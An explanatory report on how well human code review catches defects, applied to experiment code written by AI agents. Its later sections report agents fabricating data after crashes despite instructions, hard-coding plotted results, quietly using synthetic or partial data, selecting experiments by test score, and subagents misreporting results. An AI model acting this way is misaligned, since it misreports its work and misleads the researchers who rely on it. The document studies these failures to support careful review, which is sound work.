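# How well human code review catches defects, and what that means for experiment code written by AI agents

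## What code review is and how its success is measured

In code review, a person other than the author reads a piece of code to judge it and look for defects before anyone relies on it. Programmers have done this in an organised way since the 1970s, first in meetings where they went through a program line by line and now mostly on a screen, one small change at a time. The classic measurements of code review come from commercial software such as operating systems, compilers and conferencing tools.

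Research requires checking a different kind of code, called *experiment code*, which prepares data, trains or runs a model, and computes the numbers that a research claim rests on. An AI agent (a language model that plans, writes and runs code over many steps) can produce all of this code, and a person then has to decide whether to believe the results.

A researcher might ask an AI agent to find out which of two fine-tuning methods works better. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data. The agent writes 1,200 lines of code that load the data, train a model with each method, score both models and print a table. The code runs without error messages, and one method wins by a few points. The researcher then has to decide whether to believe the table.

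We assume that code like this contains, on average, two *result-changing defects*, meaning errors that alter a reported number enough to alter the conclusion. No measurement supports this number. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, which summarizes a study at Cisco by the firm that sold Cisco its review software, gives a rule of thumb of at least 50 defects of all kinds per 1,000 lines of new code. At 50 per 1,000, the agent's 1,200 lines would contain 60 defects, so we are assuming that one in thirty is serious enough to overturn the finding. The article warns that such rules break easily when the language or the type of project changes.

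### The formal inspection

The oldest well-documented method of code review is the *inspection*, a formal review with set roles, preparation and a meeting. Fagan described it in the 1976 paper *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, when IBM had been using it for about three years. Fagan thought four people made a good team: a moderator and the program's designer, coder and tester. The moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, runs the meeting and follows up on the repairs. If one person did several of the other three jobs, colleagues from similar projects fill the vacant roles.

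Each member first studies the material alone, along with a list of the error types found most often in recent inspections and how to spot them. This preparation exposes a few flagrant errors, but Fagan expected the meeting to find most of them. At the meeting, a reader, usually the coder, paraphrases the material aloud, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once. The others interrupt with questions, pursuing each only until they recognise an error. The moderator records the error's type and severity, and the reading resumes. The team does not redesign the material or look for solutions during the meeting, because Fagan believed that a team works best with one objective at a time. The moderator writes a report within a day, the author makes the repairs, and the moderator checks that every item is resolved. If the repairs changed more than five percent of the material,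 the team inspects all of it again.

Fagan planned for a slow *reading rate* (lines of code reviewed per hour). For operating-system code, he allowed 125 lines an hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting. He also limited sessions to two hours, twice a day, because teams found fewer errors after two hours. At those rates, each member would need almost ten hours to prepare for the agent's 1,200 lines, and the group would need eight hours of meetings over two days. Fagan called the figures conservative, and a team at the insurer Aetna went four to six times faster on a business application.

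### Review of a change on a screen

Few teams now hold such meetings. *Modern Code Review*, a case study of code review at Google, describes lightweight, tool-based review as the norm in many kinds of open-source and industrial projects. The unit of review is the *change*, the set of added and altered lines that an author submits together. On GitHub, this is called a pull request.

In Google's account of its process, the author uploads the change with a written description, and the tool produces a diff, which marks what differs from the existing code. One or more reviewers open the diff and comment on particular lines. The author replies, revises the change and uploads a new version, and this repeats until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". By default, one such approval is enough. The approval doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the code.

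In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 Microsoft employees review code. Their review window showed the list of changed files, the author's description, the highlighted code and everybody's comments. The reviewers found it hardest to understand the change, especially the reason for it. Some tried to run the code. The study estimates that reviewers asked the author in person 20 to 40 percent of the time.

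According to lecture slides from Lund University (2020), the median change at Google is 24 lines long, and fewer than a quarter of changes have more than one reviewer. Like the typical Google reviewer, the researcher reads alone and without a meeting, but the change she is reading is fifty times the median length.

### What counts as a defect

People need to agree on what a defect is before they can count defects, but they mostly haven't. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, found three definitions in the literature. The narrowest covers only what makes the program fail or give unsatisfactory results when it runs. A wider definition includes any incorrect code, whether or not it causes a failure. The widest includes every departure from good quality, such as a badly named variable.

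Fagan defined a defect fairly narrowly, as a condition that causes malfunction or prevents the expected results. He was looser in practice, and his sample error list includes a minor entry for an explanatory remark that "needs expansion". The Cisco study used a very broad definition. According to Conley's notes on the study, a defect was any change to the code that would not have happened without the review. Defect figures from IBM and Cisco may therefore count very different things.

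The choice of definition matters because most of what reviewers find does not affect what the program does. Mäntylä and Lassenius applied the widest definition to nine industrial and 23 student reviews, and 75 percent of the 759 findings had no effect on visible function. These were *maintainability defects*, flaws that make code harder to understand or modify. A company that will maintain a program for ten years has good reason to remove them, and Google ranks the comprehensibility of a change above its correctness among the benefits of review. But Mäntylä and Lassenius point out that looking for such flaws makes very little sense in code that nobody will develop further, and a script written to produce one table is close to being such code.

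The researcher is worried about a narrower class of defects, *silent errors*, which raise no error message and produce plausible output. She would notice if the agent's program crashed, but a silent error can mislead her, especially if it is large enough to change which method appears to perform best.

### Three measures that people confuse

The number that bears on her decision is the *catch rate*:

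catch rate = defects found by review ÷ all defects present

Fagan defined the same ratio as "error detection efficiency". If there are two result-changing defects on average and review catches a fraction *c* of them, 2 × (1 − *c*) remain on average after correct repairs. If defects also occur independently and the reader is equally likely to catch each one, the number remaining follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability that none remain is e^(−2(1 − *c*)). This probability is about 14 percent without review, 37 percent with a catch rate of 50 percent, and 67 percent with a catch rate of 80 percent. Even a reader who catches 80 percent of defects would therefore be wrong to trust such a table about one time in three. These catch rates are illustrative; experiments have measured real ones.

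Published studies often report defect density instead, which is the number of defects found per 1,000 lines of code. SmartBear's *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* specifies that this means how many defects the reviewers find, "not how many there are". AgileConnection nonetheless uses density to measure how effective a review was. Its argument is that when two reviewers read the same code, the one who finds more defects has clearly done better, and that dividing by length extends the comparison to different pieces of code. That extension works only if all the code had the same number of defects per line before review.

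People who argue that review is not really about bugs cite a different figure, the share of review comments that concern defects. Bacchelli and Bird classified 570 comments from Microsoft's tool and found that 78 (14 percent) concerned defects, while 165 (29 percent) concerned improvements to style, readability and the like. This is good evidence of what reviewers comment on, but it gives no information about the defects they missed. Because the sample consisted of discussion threads, a single defect could also account for several comments.

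Both of these figures can rise while the catch rate falls. In the invented case below, each defect found gets exactly one comment.

| | Review A | Review B |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in the change | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defects present | 5 | 20 |
| Defects found | 4 | 8 |
| Comments written | 20 | 16 |
| **Defects found per 1,000 lines** | 4 | 8 |
| **Share of comments about defects** | 20% | 50% |
| **Catch rate** | 80% | 40% |
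| Defects left in the code | 1 | 12 |

Review B has double the density of review A, and more than double the share of comments that identify defects, because its code was worse. Yet it leaves twelve defects where review A leaves one. The share can mislead even when the code is the same. If the agent's change contains two defects, a reviewer who finds both and adds 18 remarks about naming has a share of 10 percent, while a reviewer who finds only one and makes no other comments has a share of 100 percent.

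Defect density was hard to interpret in the Cisco study. In about 15 percent of the reviews, authors had annotated their code for the reviewers beforehand, and those reviews found barely any defects. The authors may have noticed and fixed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out. Density is low either way, so the investigators had to read 300 of the reviews before they settled on the first explanation.

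Fagan noted the same limit when he ranked program modules by errors found per 1,000 lines to pick out the worst ones for more inspection or testing. The ranking holds only if the inspections all caught a fairly constant fraction of the errors. Density is still useful for comparing inspections of similar code. Slides from the University of Maryland (2010) describe an experiment at Lucent that varied the number and size of inspection teams over 88 inspections of a single compiler and used observed density to compare the results. Code from one project and one small group of developers is more likely to be equally faulty throughout.

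### The unknown total

Few studies of working software report the catch rate, because calculating it requires the total number of defects. Harvey Mudd College's *Testing and Bug Discovery* explains to students that nobody can count the bugs that nobody has found. People therefore use a substitute for the true total, and there are two common ways to get one.

One way is to plant *seeded defects*, which are errors inserted on purpose so that the number present is known. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this in 1972, and *Software Quality*, a 1998 article in Dr. Dobb's, gives a simple version. One member of a team hides 100 defects in a program and the others find 70 of them. If they are equally good at finding the program's original defects, about 30 percent of those also remain. If they also found 14 original defects, for example, the estimate would be 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20 original defects, with six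 still hidden.

The measured catch rate is accurate only if the reader is equally good at finding planted faults and real ones. Planted faults tend to be small changes, such as one variable swapped for another or a comparison reversed, because those are easy to make. A mistake in the agent's program might instead consist of test examples that leaked into the training data through three separate functions, each correct when read alone. If the planted faults are easier to spot than the real ones, the measured catch rate will be too high. It is also imprecise when few faults are planted. A reader who finds seven of ten has a measured catch rate of 70 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 35 to 93 percent. And the researcher cannot use this method to measure her own reviewing by planting the faults herself, since she would know where to look.

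The alternative is to wait and count the defects that surface later. Course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) give the approximation as the number of defects found in review divided by that number plus the number found afterwards. Fagan used it for the Aetna program. Design and code inspections had together found 38 errors per 1,000 statements, later testing found 8 more, and six months of actual use found none, so he took 46 as the total and reported 82 percent. PPI's *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (2021) describes a version with a shorter wait, in which a company adds the defects customers report in the first 90 days after release. This version measures all the work done before release, including testing, so it is a poor measure of review alone.

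Any such total includes only the defects found so far. Michael Bolton, a software tester who writes at DevelopSense, recalls a client that counted escaped defects for six months after each release. Its big corporate customers were slow to install updates and had barely used the software by then. One of his readers added that many defects a team finds during development might never have shown up in use. Those count as catches, while equally obscure defects that the team missed never enter the total. Both effects make the review look better than it was.

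This problem is worse for experiment code than for most software, because experiment code has no customers to report defects. Suppose the researcher finds one of the agent's two defects and misses the other, which is silent. Until somebody repeats the comparison with independent code, the count of later defects stays at zero, and the formula gives a catch rate of 1 ÷ (1 + 0), or 100 percent, when the true rate is 50 percent. She can't learn from her own record what share of defects she catches, so she has to use a catch rate from experiments in which someone else knew how many defects there were.

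## Which errors in AI-written experiment code change the result

Before she reviews the agent's 1,200 lines, the researcher needs to know which errors could change her conclusion. Some change the numbers without affecting it. If a tenth of the answers in the test set are wrong, for example, both methods lose roughly the same number of points, and the better one usually still scores higher. An error can overturn her finding when it favours one of the two methods, or when it adds a random difference as large as the gap between their scores.

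### Five silent errors in code

The Python sketches below are invented. Each would run without an error message and print a believable number.

A test score should measure how a model handles examples it has not seen. If test data leak into the training data, the score partly measures memorization. The code below enlarges a set of 2,000 questions by making five reworded copies of each, and only then splits the copies into training and test data.

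```python
questions = load_examples("questions.jsonl")
copies = [c for q in questions for c in reword(q, times=5)]
random.shuffle(copies)
train, test = copies[:8000], copies[8000:]
```

Almost every test question has a reworded copy in the training data because the code rewords the questions before splitting the data. It should split the data first. The leak raises both methods' scores, but the method that memorises more gains more, so the leak can determine which method scores higher.

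A program can also compute the right metric on the wrong subset of the data. Language models sometimes reply in a form that the scoring code can't read, and this loop skips those replies:

```python
scores = []
for q in test:
    answer = extract_answer(model.reply(q.text))
    if answer is None:
        continue
    scores.append(answer == q.correct)
accuracy = sum(scores) / len(scores)
```

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the program calculates accuracy using only the answers it can read. Method A gives 1,000 readable answers, 700 of them correct, so the program prints 70 percent. Method B gives 800 readable answers, 600 of them correct, so the program prints 75 percent. Over all 1,000 questions, B scored 60 percent, so the program puts B five points ahead of A when it is actually ten points behind.

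The next error replaces data that failed to load with made-up data.

```python
try:
    data = load_examples(path)
except Exception:
    data = make_placeholder_examples(1000)
```

A mistyped file name is enough to trigger the fallback. Everything after these four lines then works normally, but the table describes data that have nothing to do with the experiment's question. Fallbacks are good practice in many products, where a degraded service is better than none, and programmers also use them to try out a program before the real data arrive.

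Unfair treatment of the baseline (the existing method that a new one has to beat) is harder to recognise as an error. The numbers in this sketch are learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model.

```python
new = max(train_and_score("new", r) for r in [1e-5, 3e-5, 1e-4, 3e-4])
old = train_and_score("old", 1e-3)
```

The new method gets four attempts, while the baseline gets one, at a learning rate that may be far too high for it. Both scores are accurate, but the comparison favors the new method. To notice this, a reviewer has to know what settings would suit the baseline. In a real program, the lines that define the two methods' settings may also be in separate configuration files.

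Finally, the program may report the best of many runs as if it were the only one. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, so the same method gets a slightly different score with each seed.

```python
scores = [train_and_score("new", seed=s) for s in range(20)]
print("new method:", max(scores))
```

If the two methods are equally good, the best of 20 runs of one has a 20 in 21 chance of beating a single run of the other. If scores also follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, the average margin is about 1.9 points, close to the "few points" in the researcher's table.

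Here the error is visible in the loop. But if the agent instead ran a script twenty times, changing it a little each time, and handed over only the last version, the code would contain no trace of the other nineteen runs. She would need a log of everything the agent executed. The position paper *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) argues that such logging has to be automatic, since nobody can document 10,000 configurations after an agent has tried them overnight.

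### No right answer and no users

Experiment code has no customers to report defects, and it usually has no known right answer to check against. Someone testing a payroll program, by contrast, can calculate one employee's pay by hand and compare it with the program's output.

The researcher commissioned the experiment to find out which method is better, so she can check the result only against her expectations. She will probably go back to the code if the result surprises her, but probably not if she welcomes it, so errors that favour the method she expected to win are the most likely to go unnoticed. Other researchers are the closest thing she has to users, and they may notice a problem when they try to build on her result. Two cases from before AI agents show how slowly that can happen.

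Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published five papers on the structures of two transporters, proteins that move substances across cell membranes. The group worked out the structures from how protein crystals scatter X-rays. *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (Jeffrey, 2009) traces the mistakes in these structures to an in-house program that converted the measurements from one form to another. The program swapped the two members of each pair of measurements, which flipped the sign of the difference between them. Later steps produced a mirror image of the true map, and the group fitted a normal, unmirrored protein into it.

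Jeffrey flipped the same sign in good data from two other proteins to see whether anything would look wrong. The statistics crystallographers use to monitor this step were almost the same as with the correct sign. A sharp map would have shown the protein's helices twisting the wrong way, but the first Scripps map was too coarse to show this clearly.

There was one warning sign, a high free R factor, which measures how badly a model fits data held out of the fitting. The group attributed this to disorder in the crystals and fitted 16 copies of the model at once, which lowered it. The group had also picked the held-out data at random, even though crystal symmetry made them related to the data used for fitting, and had discarded the weakest measurements. Both choices made the fit look better. The first is an example of the leak described earlier, and the second is an example of using the wrong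 subset.

Other specialists had doubts from the start. Christopher Higgins, who worked on the same family of proteins, told Gawrylewski in *Retractions unsettle structural bio* that his side "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". Another group provided the proof in September 2006 by publishing the structure of a related transporter. Chang's group retracted the papers in 2006 and 2007, after other scientists had cited them 729 times. *Sign Error => Five Papers Retracted* (2007) quotes the biochemist Gregory Petsko, who writes that some scientists had been unable to publish results that contradicted the structures, and that at least one had lost a grant application for this reason. Reviewers had no known correct structure to check against, so they had judged other people's data by the incorrect ones. Nobody outside the group could have found the flipped sign by reading the program, because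 its source code was unavailable.

The damage in the other case is less certain. Chemists often identify a molecule by comparing its measured nuclear magnetic resonance signals with calculated ones. The molecule can take several shapes, so the calculation has to combine the signal of each shape with that shape's energy. A set of Python scripts published in 2014 automated this. Much simplified, the faulty part worked like this:

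```python
energies = [read(f) for f in glob("*energy*")]
signals = [read(f) for f in glob("*signal*")]
for e, s in zip(energies, signals):
    combine(e, s)
```

The `glob` function lists files in whatever order the operating system returns them. If that order is alphabetical, the script's lists of energies and signals match, but otherwise it can pair the energy of one shape with the signal of another. The code looks correct to anyone who doesn't know that `glob` doesn't sort.

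Five years later, *Characterization of Leptazolines A-D, Polar Oxazolines from the Cyanobacterium Leptolyngbya sp* (Neupane, Neupane et al., 2019) reported the fault after the scripts gave different results on different computers. According to Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts*, Windows 10 gave the correct value of 173.2, while Ubuntu gave 172.4 and one version of macOS gave 172.7. Chemistry World reported that more than 150 papers had cited the scripts, though not all will have used the code. ChemistryViews pointed out that papers seldom state the operating system used, so the extent of the harm may never be known.

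### Errors that agents have made

Agents' errors are easiest to identify when the right answer is already known. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 published physics computations that experts at Peking University had already reproduced. An agent received each paper and had to write the code from scratch, and a second AI agent graded the work against the experts' code and numbers. The best of the systems tested in March 2026, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78 percent for understanding the method, 43 percent for the correctness of its code and 21 percent for matching the experts' numbers. No system scored above 90 percent on every measure in any task. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so these scores are probably out of date, but the types of error are still useful to a reviewer.

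Many of the programs described the right equations, ran to the end and gave wrong output. In one task, the agent reversed a threshold condition, which excluded the most important part of the process it was simulating. In another, it left out a reordering step, which shifted a light pulse so far in time that almost none of it remained in the window being studied. A nuclear physics program solved a simpler equation than the paper required. It got the overall binding energies and nuclear sizes about right, so someone who checked only the binding energies would have accepted it, but the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 units where the tolerance was 0.5.

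In several tasks, the agent made up the data after its simulation crashed or ran too slowly. It filled the output files from a simple formula or fixed numbers, although its instructions forbade this. One program contained a nearly complete simulation, but the plotting scripts bypassed it and drew decay curves from hard-coded constants. A reviewer who read the simulation carefully and skimmed the plotting code would have studied code that had no effect on the figures.

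*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports a similar failure on a smaller scale, in which an agent reading experimental measurements off a published figure ignored some points and invented others. It also reports that agents tend to copy mistakes from published descriptions, so a program can match its source paper exactly and still be wrong.

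The agents in these examples were reproducing or extending known science. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) instead used a task that the team invented so that no model could have met it in training. The task was to classify strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. The paper tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out a whole machine-learning study and write the paper. The models behind them are now old. The AI Scientist v2, for example, wrote its code with OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025.

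To test for leaks, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels. A classifier that never sees the test labels can then score no more than about 80 or 70 percent, so a clearly higher score suggests that something is wrong. Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory turned out to have trained on test data. But in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data it was given or generated its own, and three of those runs reported 100 percent accuracy. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of 20 runs, without mentioning it in either of the resulting papers. Luo and colleagues found a stated reason in the log of one of those two runs, which was that synthetic data would make training or prototyping faster.

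Luo and colleagues found a more serious problem in how the systems chose which experiment to report. Each system generates several candidate experiments and picks the most promising, and the selection step has access to the test scores. They gave this step sets of five candidates in which the one with the best training and validation results also had the best test score. They then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. The AI Scientist v2 had never picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results, but after the reversal it did so in 49 percent of 200 trials. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1 to 10 percent. This is the best-of-many error, and because it is built into the system that runs the experiments, someone who reads only the winning experiment's script won't find it.

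The team then measured how much better an auditor detects flaws when it sees more than the paper. For each of four flaws, the team assembled 200 of the systems' projects, half of which had the flaw. The auditor, a language model (a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash), had to say whether the flaw was present, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Flaw | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | Correct verdicts from the paper, logs and code |
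|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of test datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data leaking into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| **All four** | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the model did no better than chance. The logs and code helped a lot, especially with leaks, but the model still missed 22 percent of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the sound ones. The experiment compared only these two conditions, so it can't separate the value of the code from that of the logs. Leaks and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the team planted them by hand, which may have made them easier to spot. These figures don't measure how well a human reader would have done, but they suggest that the researcher should ask the agent for its logs and not rely on a written summary.

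The best evidence on newer models comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers, with six days per question and $3,000 of model use. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the agents' versions. The agents did all the engineering without human help, including repairing rented machines that kept crashing, but the graders rejected both of their papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

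The graders objected mainly to the choice of data and to the reasoning. One agent was studying the personas that language models adopt. Its grader found that the five main traits looked hand-picked, that the training data were small for no good reason, and that one of the measures might be circular. "The results seem clearly a result of post hoc choices," he wrote. The other agent was looking for a way to detect when a model's input data have changed in character. After a few signals from inside the model failed, it concluded that no such signal would work, which the grader called "a huge leap". Faults like these can invalidate a conclusion as thoroughly as a leak can, but they aren't in any line of code. A reviewer who checks only whether each line does what it should will miss them, so the researcher also has to ask whether the data and measures could have answered her question.

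The baseline problem came up too, in the agent's own automated review. The second paper compared methods that the agent had reprogrammed itself, and a reprogrammed baseline may be a bad copy of the original. According to the review, this comparison is weaker evidence than beating the code that the original developers released.

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and logs and found no significant case of hidden or misrepresented results, although seven of 11 collaborators had predicted, before seeing any results, that the agents would cherry-pick or otherwise massage their findings. The agents also dropped attractive claims that their experiments failed to support. In five instances, a subordinate agent made up or misreported a result, but the lead agent, which was instructed to double-check, caught all five. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.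 But the study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Because the search was for misrepresentation, it also doesn't show how many unintentional silent errors the code contained.

### Comparisons of human and AI code

None of these studies shows whether an agent makes more result-changing errors than a person would, and the very large comparisons of human and AI code don't measure this either. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, examined over 500,000 samples of Python and Java written by people or by ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The AI code was simpler and more repetitive, with more unused elements and leftover debugging code, while the human code had more maintainability problems. The AI code had fewer defects overall than the human code in Python, but many more in Java.

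*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) extended the comparison to C and to 787,562 pairs of functions, using OpenAI's GPT models and the same two families of coding models. Each pair matched a human function with an AI version written from the human's description of it. The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones. The team also tried Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks and found defects in about two thirds of its answers. Those tasks came from a collection that the team had selected for being prone to problems, so the result isn't an estimate of how often the model goes wrong in general.

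Both studies counted defects with static analysis tools, which scan a program's text for suspicious patterns without running it. Such a tool can report that a function uses a variable before giving it a value, or that its branching is too complicated, but it has no information about what the experiment should measure. Four of the five sketches above are ordinary Python and unlikely to trigger a warning. The one with made-up data probably would, because the usual Python tool flags code that catches every kind of error. Both studies also looked at single functions or short pieces of code, whereas a leak may run through several functions.

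Unused parameters (inputs that a function accepts and then ignores) can change the result of an experiment. Improta and colleagues found that they were typical of the AI-written code they studied. In most software they are just clutter. But if an agent's training function ignores the learning rate it is given, every run uses the default, and a table meant to compare two tuned methods shows results for untuned ones.

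## How many defects one reviewer finds

Measuring a catch rate requires a program with known defects. Participants read or test the program, and the experimenter counts how many of those defects they report. Several researchers did this between the 1970s and the 1990s, mainly to learn whether reading code works better than running it. Their participants typically found half of the defects or fewer, in programs far shorter than the agent's 1,200 lines.

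### Four experiments with known defects

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, studied 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland and 32 professional programmers from NASA and one of its contractors. The four test programs were a text formatter, a routine that plots points on a grid, a set of list-handling functions, and a bibliographic database. They ranged from 145 to 365 lines and contained 34 faults in all. Each participant worked on three programs and used a different method on each, so a few unusually able people could not skew the comparison toward one method. At least 19 of the 34 faults were mistakes the original programmers had made, which makes the results less dependent on planted faults.

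The readers received the code and its specification (a description of what the program should do), but could not run anything. The code had no comments, which Basili and Selby regard as the worst case for a reader. They had taught everyone to read by *stepwise abstraction*, in which the reader writes down what each small block of code computes, combines these notes into descriptions of larger blocks until she has described the whole program, and then compares her description with the specification. A reader who applied this to the scoring loop that skips unreadable replies would write that it divides the correct answers by the readable answers. She would notice the fault when she compared this with the specification, which requires accuracy over all the questions.

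Basili and Selby compared code reading with two ways of testing. In *functional testing*, the tester sees only the specification and chooses inputs that seem likely to expose faults. In *structural testing*, the tester sees the code and chooses inputs until every statement has run at least once.

Code readers found 54 percent of the faults on average, functional testers about 55 percent and structural testers 41 percent. Professionals found about 60 percent by reading and students about 49 percent, figures inferred from the differences between methods that Basili and Selby report.

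*Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques* (Lott and Rombach, 1996) compares this experiment with three similar ones. Hetzel ran the earliest in 1976. Myers ran the next with IBM employees on a training course and reported it in *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (1978). Kamsties and Lott repeated the Basili and Selby design in 1995 with German students and new programs in C.

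| Experiment | Participants | Programs | Defects present | Time | Average share found | Spread between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hetzel | 39 students and professionals | 3, of 64 to 170 statements | 9, 15 and 25 types of failure | At most 3.5 or 4.5 hours per program | About 50% of the failures that appeared; readers did worse than testers | Best 2 to 3 times as good as worst |
| Myers | 59 professionals | 1, of 63 statements | 15 | No limit for testers; private preparation and a 90-minute meeting for readers | About 33%, all methods together | Very large |
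| Basili and Selby | 42 students, 32 professionals | 4, of 145 to 365 lines | 6, 7, 9 and 12 | 3.3 hours per program on average | 54% by reading; 50% by all methods together | Standard deviation of 29 points for reading |
| Kamsties and Lott, second run | 23 students | 3, of 260 to 282 lines | 11, 11 and 14 | 3 to 4 hours per program | About 50%, all methods together | Large |

Only the 54 percent is a catch rate for people reading alone. Myers had 27 of his participants read in teams of three, and the teams did no better than individual testers. A single reader might well have found less than a third of the faults in Myers's program, even though it had only 63 statements.

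Lack of effort is unlikely to explain the misses, because Hetzel paid each participant between $75 and $200, in 1976 dollars, depending on how well they did. The programs were also short, which should have helped. Lott and Rombach warn that results from very small programs may not hold when professionals test large systems. The difference in size is one reason to expect the researcher to have a lower catch rate.

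### Differences between people and between programs

Readers in Basili and Selby's experiment varied widely in how many faults they found. The standard deviation was 29 percentage points, so a reader one standard deviation below the average found 25 percent of the faults, and one equally far above it found 83 percent. Across all three methods, some people found every fault in a program and others found none.

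Part of this spread comes from differences between the programs. The professionals, using all three methods, found on average 5.2 of the seven faults in the list functions (75 percent), 4.2 of the nine in the text formatter (47 percent) and 3.4 of the 12 in the database program (28 percent). The list functions were easy perhaps because four of their seven faults, judging by their descriptions, look like the same mistake repeated. A function treats a list with one element as empty or counts one element too few. Someone who has understood the mistake in one function knows what to look for in the next.

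The database program was the longest of the four, and several of its faults produce no error message, like the silent errors in experiment code. It made two index entries for a word that appeared twice in a title, cut off words longer than 12 characters, and gave wrong results when two updates concerned the same record. Since there was only one program of this kind, we can't tell from the experiment whether its length or the type of fault made its faults harder to find. But the agent's program is longer still, and the errors that worry the researcher are silent, so 28 percent may be a better guide for her than 54 percent.

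Experience only weakly predicts how many faults a reviewer finds. The most senior professionals, who averaged 15 years of experience, found 5.0 faults per program, while the juniors found 3.9. Across all 74 participants, the correlation between years of experience and faults found was only 0.22, and the students' grades did not predict their results. Hetzel found that people who had taken more computer science courses performed better, but Myers found no large correlation with testing experience, and Kamsties and Lott found none with experience of the programming language. A long career in machine learning is therefore weak evidence that a researcher reads code well.

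The researcher's own impression of how well she did is somewhat better evidence, although it is probably too favourable. After each session, Basili and Selby asked the professionals what share of the faults they thought they had found. On average they guessed 75 percent, but they had found 50 percent. Code readers' estimates tracked their results most closely, with a correlation of 0.79, while functional testers' estimates had no relation to their results. The correlation means that readers who thought they had found more generally had, but nearly all of them could still have guessed too high. So if the researcher feels that she missed a lot, she should take that seriously, but feeling that she caught three quarters of the defects is no reason to assume that she did.

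### What readers found that testers missed

The four experiments gave conflicting results on whether reading or testing finds more defects. Hetzel's readers did worse than his testers. Myers saw no significant difference in the number of faults found, but his reading teams needed the most time per fault. Basili and Selby's professionals found a share of the faults by reading that was 16 percentage points higher than the average for the other two methods, and they found 3.3 faults an hour, against 1.8. Their students gained no such advantage from reading. Kamsties and Lott's students did about equally well with every method at noticing that something was wrong, and functional testing was the quickest.

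Basili and Selby suggest that reading did better in their experiment because Hetzel and Myers had used other ways of reading. This is plausible for Myers, whose teams had no fixed method, but less convincing for Hetzel, whose technique seems very close to stepwise abstraction. As Lott and Rombach describe it, readers described the smallest pieces of code, combined these into a description of the whole and compared that with the specification. Hetzel's results also differed more between programs than between methods, so the choice of programs alone might explain the conflict. *Applying meta analytical procedures to software engineering experiments* reports an attempt to combine experiments of this type statistically, but their results differed too much to support a single reliable conclusion.

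The evidence that the two approaches find different faults is stronger. Basili and Selby sorted the faults in their study into classes, three of which are especially relevant to experiment code.

| Class of fault | Reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface: a part of the program makes a wrong assumption about something outside it | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Control: the program takes the wrong branch for some input | 43% | 67% | 49% |
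| Omission: something that should be in the code is missing | 56% | 61% | 39% |

(Omission belongs to a separate classification, so a fault can count both as an omission and as one of the other types.)

Readers were clearly better than testers at finding interface faults, though they still missed more than half of them. Basili and Selby attribute the difference to stepwise abstraction, which makes a reader work out what each part needs from the others, while a tester sees only the final output. A leak of test data through three functions that are each correct on their own is an interface fault. Functional testers did better on control faults, such as a reversed condition, because a well-chosen input sends the program down the wrong branch and the output shows the error.

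Encouragingly, readers found omissions about as often as other faults, even though missing code leaves nothing on the page to look at. But they had a specification to compare the code with. A researcher who gave the agent a two-sentence request has much less to compare against, and a missing step, such as removing duplicate questions before splitting the data, may not contradict anything in the request.

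The testers' inputs made 68 percent of the faults visible in the output, but the testers reported only 70 percent of those, so they caught just under half of all the faults. Nearly three quarters of the people who tested the text formatter had the misspelt error message "word to long" on their own printouts and did not report it, perhaps because they did not count spelling as a fault. The test inputs covered 97 percent of the statements on average, and testers who covered more statements found no more faults.

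All these testers could look up the correct output in the specification, but the researcher can't look up the correct numbers for her table. Reading the code has an advantage here, because she only needs to know how the program should compute each number, not what the number should be.

### Higher figures from industry

Companies have reported much higher percentages for formal inspections. The best-known figure is Fagan's 82 percent for the program at Aetna, where inspections found 38 of the 46 known errors per 1,000 statements. A team of inspectors could reach that figure if each reader caught about 50 percent of the errors.

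The 82 percent figure comes from team inspections of both the design and the code. If four readers each caught half of the defects, and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 94 percent.

The total of 46 also leaves out errors that nobody found. If the 8 errors that Aetna's testers found were only half of those that reached them, roughly as in the experiments, then 16 errors per 1,000 statements reached testing, the true total was 54, and the inspections caught 70 percent. No other error was reported in six months of use, which suggests that not many serious ones remained, but this is weak evidence about errors that would appear only in unusual circumstances.

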